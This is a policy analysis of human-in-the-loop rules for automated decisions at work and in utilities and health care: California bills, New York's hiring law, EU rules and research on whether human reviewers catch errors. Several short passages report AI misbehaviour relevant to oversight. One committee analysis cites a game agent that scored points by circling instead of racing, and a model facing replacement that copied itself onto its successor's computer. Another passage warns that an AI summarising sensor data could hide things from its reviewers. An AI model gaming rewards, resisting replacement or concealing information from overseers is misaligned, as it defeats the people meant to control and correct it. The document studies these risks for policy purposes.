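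McNerney's new bill contains a partial answer, which SB 7 lacked. Under the signed law, if someone shows that an employer used an ADS to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the law. This burden of proof could be powerful because the employer holds the records. A manager who had no notes, held no interviews and followed the software's recommendations 97% of the time would struggle to prove that he had mostly used his own judgement.

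The clause depends on evidence that the employer used an ADS, though, and the worker may have no way to get that evidence. SB 7 would have required her employer to tell her about the system within 30 days of hiring her and to keep a list of every ADS in use. The signed law requires a notice only after a decision that relied primarily on the system, so an employer who denies relying primarily on it also has a reason not to send the notice that might have prompted a complaint.

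There also seems to be a drafting mistake. The burden of proof shifts to the employer after proof that an ADS was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". That phrase omits termination and includes deactivation, which the law no longer covers anywhere else. An employer might therefore argue that it has no burden of proof in dismissal cases. A court could well reject this by treating dismissal as a form of discipline, but the first dismissed worker to rely on the clause may have to persuade the court to do so.

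She can't bring the case under SB 947 herself. The March bill would have let her or her union sue for damages, but the signed law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, who can seek injunctions and punitive damages as well as the $500 penalty. Another late change, shown in CalMatters' record of the bill's versions, authorises the commissioner to enforce the law instead of requiring it.

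The privacy regulations that Newsom mentioned in his veto message may fill part of the gap. From January 2027, the California Privacy Protection Agency will require many larger businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions about them, including employment decisions. SB 947 leaves those regulations in force, and they cover contractors. But they apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover an employer if a person understands the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

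That describes useful review better than anything in SB 947 does. Unfortunately, it appears in the regulations as a way for businesses to avoid giving the notice, and the business is the first to judge whether its own reviewer meets the standard.

Complying may take little work, which gives employers a reason not to falsely deny that they relied "primarily" on software. If a reviewer can reread the timecards in five minutes and write "corroborated", a false denial saves the employer very little time. Its main benefit is that the employer doesn't have to tell a dismissed employee that software was the main reason. Some employers will strongly want to avoid saying this, and their lawyers may want to avoid it even more.

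### What employers did in New York

New York City has already tried a law that lets employers judge how much their software influences their decisions. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that score or classify people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

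The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. The second test is about as good a definition of "primarily" as a legislature is likely to write, but it still leaves the employer to say how much weight it gave the output.

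For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as job applicants might, for the audits and notices that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, each less than 5% of the sample.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and some may have used one but given it little weight. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell an employer who is exempt from one who is ignoring the law. We therefore can't learn much from their study about how many employers cheat, but it is very good evidence that a regulator who waits for employers to declare themselves covered will have few to regulate.

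The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that at least some of the silence was unlawful. The city agency in charge had received only two complaints in about two years. It checked 32 companies and found one apparent case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

California's rule could work better than New York's in some respects. Once someone has shown that an employer used an ADS, the employer has to justify its claim about "primarily". New York's rule has no equivalent. People who have just lost a job also have a stronger reason to complain than applicants who never heard back. California employers should be less tempted to deny that the law applies, because admitting it only requires them to arrange a review and send a private notice, while a New York employer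 must pay for an audit and publish figures that might embarrass it.

Detecting violations, however, will be much harder. Students could check New York employers' websites because the law required the documents to be public. In California the notice goes only to a single employee, so an employer who sends none leaves no public record of the failure. To find out how often employers deny that they relied on software, the commissioner will probably have to inspect their records. The Assembly's appropriations committee estimated that enforcing SB 7 might cost her office between hundreds of thousands and a few million dollars a year, according to the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), a floor analysis of that bill.

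### How Dutch judges told a reviewer from a rubber stamp

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

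Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies could put a person at the end of the process and claim that the article no longer applies. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, where they wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

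The most useful test came when ride-hailing drivers took Uber and its competitor Ola to court in Amsterdam. They had support from the App Drivers and Couriers Union, a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company's systems detected signs of fraud. Uber replied that its software hadn't dismissed anyone, because members of a specialist risk team had reviewed each case.

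In 2021, a district court saw no reason to doubt Uber's explanation that two members of the team had to agree before it deactivated a driver. As described, this was a stronger safeguard than SB 947, which requires one person.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023. It concluded that Uber's human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not adequately shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had or what their review had contributed, and it had deactivated the drivers without talking to them. Neither the number of people who approved the decision nor the existence of a procedure was enough to show otherwise.

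The court's approach is more demanding than California's SB 947, which mentions witness interviews as one possible source of information but never requires anyone to speak to the person who is about to lose her job. The court's approach would help the warehouse worker, because a short conversation about her 14 missed shifts will bring up the family leave, the kind of fact that software tends to lack, even if the timecard system has no record of it.

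The court's judgment against Ola covered scores as well as dismissals. Ola calculated a fraud probability score and an earnings profile for each driver, and the court held that this was automated decision-making that significantly affected drivers. Ola had to explain how it worked. The drivers in these cases mostly won information they could use to dispute a decision, rather than a general right to get their jobs back.

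In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it still had not fully complied with the appeal court's order to provide the information. SB 947's penalty is $500 per violation, so California would have to find more than a thousand violations to collect that much.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have said it hadn't decided anything, and the lender could have said its decision wasn't automated. An employer that buys scores from a software vendor is in a similar position, so the ruling may matter beyond credit.

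"Draws strongly" is as vague as "primarily". A court can apply it sensibly after hearing evidence about a particular company, but most workers never get a court hearing. The Uber drivers needed a union, a specialist organisation and about two years of appeals to establish that the people who supposedly reviewed their cases had not really done so.

### A European rule that doesn't depend on "solely"

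The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, takes a simpler approach for people who get work through apps. Article 10 requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The duty applies however the company reached the decision, even if its software played only a small part.

Article 10 also covers the reviewer, whom California's law largely leaves out. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems. The article also protects them from dismissal and other punishment for doing this work. SB 947 prohibits retaliation against employees who use or help enforce its provisions. This might cover a reviewer who rejects the software's recommendations, but the prohibition doesn't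 specifically mention reviewers. A reviewer who fears for her job could find it much easier to corroborate the recommendations than to reject them.

Article 11 lets a worker demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must give written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as closing her account or refusing to pay her. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that's impossible, compensate her.

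The directive's word "supported" has the same effect as "assist" did in California's March bill. The directive therefore entitles platform workers, whether or not they are employees, to an explanation under roughly the same condition that California's employers called unreasonable. It also forbids platforms to process personal data to predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, including the right to bargain collectively. Uber drivers in Amsterdam should soon have rights that SB 947 does not give to Uber drivers or office workers in Los Angeles.

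Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until they do, platform workers generally can't enforce it against a private company and have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. Countries will also choose their own inspectors and penalties, so reviews under the same article could be careful in one country and a formality in another.

A rule that a human must "take" a decision also doesn't guarantee that the human thinks about it. A platform might give one employee 300 proposed deactivations a day and record each click as a decision. The directive's requirements for competence and sufficient staff are meant to prevent this, but someone has to enforce them. The Uber judgment should help, because it shows judges what to ask: who the reviewer was, what she knew and whether she spoke to the worker.

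But the directive covers only platform work. A European warehouse or office worker whose employer uses the same kind of software must rely mostly on the GDPR, where the meaning of "solely" is disputed, and on any protections added by national law or a union agreement. California's law covers far more types of employer but requires much less of each. A union that wanted both broad coverage and strong protection would combine California's coverage of ordinary workplaces with the directive's requirement for a human reviewer.

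### Control over a score, and over the system that produced it

Even a very good reviewer controls only what her employer does with the output. If she finds that the warehouse worker was on leave, the employer has to discard that flag, but the software will probably make the same mistake about the next person who takes leave. SB 947 doesn't require the employer to look for other workers the software has misclassified, correct the software or tell its vendor.

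The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with the involvement of workers' representatives, how their automated systems affect workers. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, they must take steps, which may include changing the system or stopping its use. This gives people some control over how a company uses a system, which could do more good than reviewing the system's mistakes one at a time. But it doesn't limit what the developer can train the system to do.

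There is a similar gap between what the law allows and what a system can do. Suppose an employer gives an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself, the passwords to cancel shifts, lock accounts and send dismissal letters. Under SB 947 the employer may not rely solely on the agent to dismiss someone. But the law doesn't require the employer to take the passwords away, so the agent can still do all of these things, and the Labor Commissioner can act only after it has. The definition of an ADS also excludes identity and access management tools, which seem to include the software that disabled Diallo's key card.

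An employer might decide that the safest way to comply is to withhold its personnel system's passwords from an AI agent until a person approves each dismissal. That would reduce the agent's opportunity to cause harm, which is one of the conditions for active loss of control, but only within that system, and the agent would be just as capable as before.

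## Where have unions sought the power to overrule the machine?

Keeping an AI agent out of a personnel system protects people from wrongful dismissal. The same precaution matters far more in a control room that can black out a city, and in 2026 several California unions asked the legislature to require it at electric and gas utilities. Under their bill, SB 1011, someone who understood the equipment would decide whether the software could act on it. This brought the bill closer than any rule on hiring and firing to what AI safety researchers mean by oversight.

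Senator Jerry McNerney, who also wrote SB 947, wrote SB 1011. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that asks a legislator to carry it. SB 1011's sponsors were the California Federation of Labor Unions, the California School Employees Association, an engineers' union and three locals of the Utility Workers Union of America, according to the Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 1011* (2026).

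Utilities had not yet turned much of their work over to AI. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant used generative AI to search its own files when preparing federal filings. Some electric utilities used AI to spot fires on camera and to find equipment likely to start one, with good early results. The federation was worried about later uses, and argued in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026) that a small error in a map or a control recommendation could lead to a wildfire or an undetected gas leak, and that utilities might displace the experienced engineers who kept the system safe.

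### Four conditions for a reviewer

The version that the privacy committee considered in April told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's privately owned utilities, to adopt standards for their use of AI by January 2028. Staff who reviewed and approved the AI's work would have had to meet four conditions:

- They have relevant expertise in the area of operations that the AI affects.
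- They have enough information, time and access to data to evaluate its output meaningfully.
- They can reject, change or postpone what it recommends, with no adverse consequence to themselves.
- No workflow design, performance metric or operational pressure makes rejecting the output "functionally impractical".

An engineer's software might recommend moving load to another circuit on a hot, windy afternoon. To overrule it, she has to know how that circuit behaves, have the line readings and enough time to look at them, and be sure that her manager won't punish her for refusing. But a utility could meet all of these conditions and still have an engineer who never refuses. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a four-page form, or if her bonus depends on how fast she clears the queue, she will learn to accept the recommendations. The condition on workflows and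 metrics was meant to prevent this. It is unusual, and SB 947 has no similar condition.

The bill also required a utility to show that its workforce plan kept enough people in the reviewers' job classification that understaffing didn't make the review "nominal". Reviewers need enough time as well as expertise and legal authority. An engineer who receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks.

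This rule also served the unions' interest in jobs, and a neighbouring clause said that AI must not displace employees whom a utility needed for safe, affordable and reliable service. Protecting jobs and improving safety overlap more here than in a truck cab, because a second engineer doubles the time available for each decision, while a second driver who stares at the road adds little. The overlap isn't complete, since someone who cared only about safety would be happy for the utility to cut the number of recommendations instead of hiring more people to read them.

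The bill would still have had a weakness, because it promised engineers access to data without requiring that any of it reach them by a route separate from the AI. An engineer can check a recommendation against the sensors on a line, but if an AI system also filters and summarises the sensor readings, she may only be checking the AI against itself. That might matter little if the software only made unintentional errors, but it would matter a lot if the system were concealing something, which is the case that worries researchers who study loss of control.

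### A gas valve can't wait for an engineer

McNerney's first draft, from February, was far stricter. According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026), it would have required a person to approve every output of a "high-risk" automated decision system (ADS), and a licensed engineer to approve any output that amounted to an engineering decision. It would have barred utilities from using high-risk systems that could carry out actions or update records by themselves. Utilities would have had to log everything an ADS did and, before relying on it, run it for 18 months in a staging mode in which people audited and approved each change. Unions would have received 180 days' notice of any system that materially affected their members' work.

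The ban on systems that could act by themselves is the provision most relevant to loss of control. A reviewer might miss a bad command, but software without permission to send commands can't send one unless it gets around the restriction. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the ban would have reduced the AI's opportunity to undermine control.

The draft also covered equipment that nobody was worried about. An automatic recloser cuts the power when it senses a fault on a line and restores it if the fault is temporary. Some gas valves shut automatically when sensors detect an earthquake. The energy committee's staff concluded that both would count as high-risk systems, so a person might have had to approve each operation, and that this could stop utilities from following their own wildfire plans. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated systems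 at publicly owned utilities.

The utilities were right about this. If a valve shuts by mistake, people lose hot water for a while, but delaying a necessary shutoff to get approval may feed a fire. Human approval is valuable when an action is hard to undo and there is time to think, and a bill that requires approval for everything ignores both conditions. The April rewrite fixed much of the problem. It covered "artificial intelligence models" instead of every ADS and let the CPUC decide where to require human review. It also dropped the ban on independent action, though utilities' riskier models would still have needed human review and approval under the CPUC's rules.

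### What the May amendments removed

On 14 May 2026 the Senate Committee on Appropriations removed all four conditions. Its *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026) gives two reasons, that the CPUC should have more flexibility and that a simpler task would cost less. Before the amendments, the committee reported that the CPUC expected the April version to cost about $1.4 million a year. The new estimate was in the high hundreds of thousands, so the change saved utility customers perhaps half a million dollars a year in total.

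The amended text, shown alongside the deleted wording in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), would have required the CPUC to set requirements for human review of any AI use that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material effect on operations. Utilities would still have had to keep enough staff for "meaningful" review, but the CPUC would have set the number. The CPUC could still have prohibited a model that would harm service, and utilities' unions would still have been consulted on compliance plans.

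The CPUC could have restored the four conditions itself, but it would not have had to, and a union objecting to a weak standard would have had only the word "meaningful" to argue from. Flexibility is a good reason to let a regulator decide which software needs review, since a tool that searches old documents is very different from one that switches circuits. It is a much weaker reason to leave open whether reviewers get enough time or whether their employers can punish them for saying no. In August, Khan still credited SB 1011 with giving workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model, but the committee had deleted the condition containing that phrase.

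The remaining opponents included the Chamber of Commerce, San Diego Gas & Electric, Southern California Gas, several public power bodies and the state board that licenses engineers. The Chamber argued that the definition of an AI model was still broad enough to cover outage management, power plant controls and other technology that utilities had used for decades. This objection was somewhat weaker than it had been in February. The definition requires a system to be able to "infer" from its inputs how to generate an output, and a recloser that follows a fixed rule doesn't obviously infer anything. But outage software that estimates where a line has failed might, and the bill contained no list of exclusions.

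Opponents also argued that the CPUC wasn't equipped to regulate AI. The Southern California Public Power Authority, which represents publicly owned utilities, objected that its members would have to adopt an AI policy even if they used no AI.

On 28 May McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), it was still there on 31 August, the last day for the legislature to pass bills in its two-year session. Reviving the proposal will require a new bill.

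### A bill about loss of control, without the unions

DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that SB 1011 was McNerney's second attempt at a bill of this kind. The first, SB 833, had no outside sponsor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025) calls it "author-sponsored" and names two supporters, a privacy group and an organisation that campaigns for AI transparency, neither of which is a union.

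The bill's official analysis also addresses losing control of AI more directly than those of the other bills. The committee's staff called such scenarios "especially relevant" and described a system that had learned to win points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and catching fire. They also mentioned an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied itself onto the computer meant for its successor. The staff acknowledged that experts disagree about how much danger these examples reveal. McNerney said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around".

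SB 833 would have applied to state agencies that used AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, such as dams, transport and emergency services. It would have required a human in the loop in the strict sense, meaning someone who monitored the system in real time and approved any plan or action before the system carried it out.

But the agency's own oversight staff could waive the approval if they found it "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. Someone would still monitor the system, as a human on the loop, but the agency would review its actions only periodically. The exception solves the problem of the gas valve, but it would also apply most easily to the AI systems that acted fastest and most often, because approval would disrupt them most. SB 833 had no provisions on reviewers' time, performance targets, or what happened to reviewers who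 refused approval too often. It did require annual training for oversight staff and an annual assessment of each system's risks, including the risk of mass casualties.

The bill would have left out much of California's infrastructure. It did not cover privately owned utilities, and it may not have covered the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's transmission grid and plans to use AI to manage outages. The committee discussed the operator among the state agencies, but it is a nonprofit corporation. State agencies may also be poor judges of whether the systems they use are high-risk. When California's technology department surveyed them about high-risk automated systems, all 198 that replied said they had none, which the committee's staff found hard to reconcile with the agencies' broad use of AI.

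The Senate had passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0, and the committee's staff thought later changes had dealt with the industry's main complaint, which was about mandatory incident reports. But the bill failed when an Assembly committee held it in August 2026, as CalMatters' *SB 833* records. Neither the union-backed version, which had far more detailed protections for the reviewer, nor the version without union backing became law.

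### What Europe will require, and when

The European Union has already enacted a rule with similar aims. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of electricity and gas. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, decide to disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

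This covers the expertise, information and authority in SB 1011's conditions. It doesn't expressly protect the overseer from punishment, guarantee her enough time or limit the targets her employer can set. A European utility could buy a well-designed system with a clear stop button and assign it to someone whose manager counts how often she presses it. "Support" might be read to forbid that, but a court would have to interpret the word broadly. Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, since the oversight only has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. This makes it less demanding than SB 833's basic rule, but easier to apply to a recloser.

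Article 14's main advantage over both Californian bills is that it binds the company that makes the system. A utility can give its engineer time and authority, but it can't easily add an explanation or a safe way to stop the system if the vendor left them out.

The duty was supposed to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July delayed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, including energy supply and employment, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. So for now, European power companies don't have to follow Article 14 either.

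### A nurse's right to disagree

Unions had more success in health care, where the law has long reserved certain decisions about patients for licensed people. Legislators already accept this principle, so unions only had to argue that software is not licensed.

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, a bill by Assemblymember Mia Bonta. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) covered the bill in the same week that the association's members were picketing Kaiser hospitals over AI. "Now the corporations want machines to overrule us," the association's president, Sandy Reding, said in a National Nurses United press release. Hospitals, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill and said its definition of AI could cover tools that were already regulated and widely used.

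Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, after its central duty had been made much milder. The original bill prohibited AI from replacing the judgement of licensed professionals in medical settings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed this to a requirement that no clinical decision rest solely on a system's output. By late April, the bill also required health facilities to ensure that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving a decision based on the output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The wording changed again in July, and facilities now have to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability to exercise" that judgement, according to a later Medical Board analysis.

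Under the April wording, a hospital would have been in breach if a doctor approved every recommendation without reading it. The hospital can now reply that she was free to read them, because the law as signed protects her ability to use her judgment but does not require her to use it. She may choose not to, or her workload may leave her too little time.

A firmer part of the law's final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), bars facilities from using AI to independently perform any clinical function legally reserved for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Without the second prohibition, a hospital might replace a nurse with a cheaper aide who follows instructions on a tablet. The aide would be a human in the loop but would lack the training to disagree with the AI.

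It's less clear how AB 1979 will be enforced against a hospital. Violations by physicians go to the state's medical boards, and licensing boards can ask a court for an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The new section sets no fine and doesn't protect a nurse whose employer disciplines her for disagreeing with the software.

In California, unions sought to let workers override software through AB 2575, which the California Nurses Association sponsored with the state's labour federation, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The April version would have required employers to tell workers in writing that they could override the software when their judgement or the standard of care called for it, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026). That requirement had been removed by the time the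 bill reached Newsom. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), what remained was a ban on retaliating against workers "based solely" on their overriding a clinical system's output or relying on it.

Under AB 2575, a nurse who called a doctor because she thought a patient looked worse than the software's low-risk rating suggested could have complained to the Labor Commissioner if the hospital reprimanded her for overriding the rating. The commissioner could then have issued a citation or sued. The hospital couldn't have defended itself by citing a policy that required nurses to accept the rating, because the bill specifically denied such policies any weight. It could still have argued that it reprimanded her for some other reason, and the word "solely" in the bill would have made that argument attractive.

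A coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans warned senators, in a letter that the California Hospital Association published, that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override the software without supervision. A spokesman for the association told Capitol Weekly that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". The bill's author, Liz Ortega, replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

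The final text supports Ortega. It preserved nurses' duties to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow the employer's other written policies, and it did not affect negligence suits or licensing boards. A nurse who ignored an obvious emergency could still have been disciplined for it. If anything, the bill was odd from a safety point of view because it protected relying on the software as much as overriding it. A nurse who could not be punished solely for following a bad recommendation would have had slightly less reason to question the next one, although she would still have had a duty to the patient to use her own judgement.

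Workers who rely on a system's output need protection because institutions tend to blame the person nearest the accident. Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for such workers, the "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the responsibility for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. AB 2575 would also have prevented a company that developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical system from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker's failure to override it had broken the chain of causation. The company could still have presented evidence that the worker shared the fault, or that it had given clear warnings about the system's limits. This was one of the few union-sponsored provisions that would have given developers a direct financial reason to make the system itself safer, rather than just add a human who could take the blame.

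Newsom signed AB 1979, which says nurses must remain able to use their own judgement, but on the same day he vetoed AB 2575, which would have stopped hospitals from punishing nurses for using that judgement to override the machine. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists AB 2575 among the bills hospitals opposed. Newsom's veto message praised the bill's goals and urged legislators to return to them, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, judged the day a good one for unions overall.

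The federal Right to Override Act would go further than either bill by giving health workers the override right itself. Khan notes that unions and professional associations have often backed bills of this type. In California they split, with physicians' groups joining the hospitals in opposing both AB 1979 and AB 2575. Doctors may see less need for a new right to overrule software because they already give most of the orders.

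Other states have focused on reserving tasks for people, as Illinois's nursing bill would. Khan also describes a 2026 Rhode Island law that lets AI support mental health care but not replace therapeutic functions, and a 2025 Texas law that forbids using algorithms to deny health benefits. Washington instead now requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit.

Reserving a task for nurses avoids the problem of the inattentive reviewer, because the nurse has to do the assessment instead of approving one. But patients lose whatever the software would have done better. The rule can also become a formality if the software's answer is already on the nurse's screen when she starts.

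### Clauses that a union can enforce itself

Unions can also negotiate these rules with an employer, and sometimes get more than a legislature will grant. Khan reports that New York's SB 8451, as first drafted, would have let media workers accept, reject or edit whatever AI produced for their newsroom. Journalists at Politico already had a somewhat similar provision in their contract.

The PEN Guild, the union at Politico, had won a contract that required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that would materially affect members' jobs. The contract also required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico then published live AI-written summaries of political events in 2024, including the Democratic convention, and later launched a tool that generated policy reports for paying subscribers. The guild went to arbitration, and in November 2025 the arbitrator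 ruled that Politico had violated the contract.

The case shows that a general phrase such as "human oversight" can have force when someone has the standing and the money to argue about it. It also shows how slow the process is, since the ruling came more than a year after the convention, long after readers had seen the summaries.

Lisa Kresge of the UC Berkeley Labor Center maintains *Negotiating Tech*, an inventory of technology provisions in American union contracts. Khan regards such contracts as templates for legislation because they reflect how people and software interact in a particular workplace. The provisions vary widely, and some give workers a right to refuse the software instead of a right to review its output. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios, for example, bars companies from requiring writers to use AI software, so a writer who declines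 has no output to overrule.

A union usually enforces a clause by filing a formal complaint, called a grievance, with the employer. If the two sides can't settle it, the union may take the case to a neutral arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision is normally binding, and courts seldom overturn it. This process has advantages over SB 947 or AB 1979. The union doesn't have to persuade a busy state agency to investigate, and its representatives in the workplace may know about new software long before any regulator does. But the union generally decides whether a case is worth arbitrating, so a worker's complaint may go no further even if it is a good one.

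Timing is a more serious problem if the clause is meant to prevent harm. Arbitrators generally expect an employee to obey a disputed order first and file a grievance afterwards, unless the order would put her in danger. An engineer who thinks the software is about to overload a circuit would therefore get her hearing months after the outage. A well-written override clause changes this by making her refusal a permitted act under the contract instead of insubordination. SB 1011 would have given her roughly the same protection by law, through the authority to reject an output without adverse consequences.

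Most American workers have no such contract. Only about 6% of those in the private sector belong to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and many union contracts don't mention AI. Union membership is higher at utilities, so some grid engineers could bargain for the four conditions that the legislature dropped. Their employers would have to agree, and at least two of them opposed SB 1011.

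## Do human reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch?

Under the April version of SB 1011, a grid engineer would have had the expertise, information and authority to reject an AI's recommendation, and her employer could not have pressured her to accept it. But she would still have had to recognize which recommendations were wrong. Researchers have tested people on this kind of task for decades, with mostly discouraging results. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) uses those results to argue against the mandates themselves.

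Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, more than half of them laws or bills. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that people keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argued that all 41 assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but that people mostly can't. He added that requiring oversight also does harm, because it reassures the public about bad algorithms and shifts the blame for failures onto frontline staff.

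### Why Green thinks reviewers fail

Much of his case rests on automation bias. Skitka and colleagues (1999) and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), whom he cites, distinguish two kinds of error it produces. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Most human-in-the-loop mandates address only errors of commission, since they require a person to review what the software produced. If a program fails to report a gas leak, the reviewer has no output to check.

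Police in London made errors of commission when they used live facial recognition. Fussey and Murray (2020), another of Green's sources, found that officers judged the system's matches correct at three times the actual rate, although no rule required them to follow it.

In several American jurisdictions, by contrast, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. These overrides aren't all mistakes, since a judge may know something that the score leaves out, but the racial gap is much harder to defend.

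Explaining the algorithm to its reviewers doesn't reliably help either. In some of the experiments Green cites, explanations increased people's trust in incorrect recommendations.

Green does mention an exception. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, even though the county asks for a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green gives this half a sentence and contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. One good result doesn't refute him, but it does mean that reviewers can sometimes catch errors, and it would be useful to know what was different about Allegheny County.

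Green's argument about false assurance is clearest in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a score for his risk of reoffending. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence. If a score can change a sentence, the court was relying on judges to notice when the score was wrong, with little evidence that they would.

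### When the reviewer is worse at the task than the machine

Green relied on individual studies, which a critic could accuse him of cherry-picking. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is what most human-in-the-loop mandates require.

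People did better with the AI's help than without it, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. It outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when they were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Both patterns appeared in a single set of experiments that used the same interface, participants from the same pool and an equally accurate AI:

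| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

A human-in-the-loop mandate is meant to stop an employer from letting software act alone, so the fair comparison is between human review and the software alone. These results are still a reason to give software to a nurse who would otherwise assess patients without it. But a law that required a person to decide which hotel reviews were fake would have produced four more mistakes in every hundred than the software did. On this evidence, review lowers average accuracy more as the AI's lead over the people who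 check it grows, which is a problem for any mandate meant to be permanent.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had measured the AI by itself.

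AI agents did nearly all the work of that update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The human authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a "sanity check". The agents may have misread some experiments, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be an artefact because it closely matches the earlier, human-run analysis.

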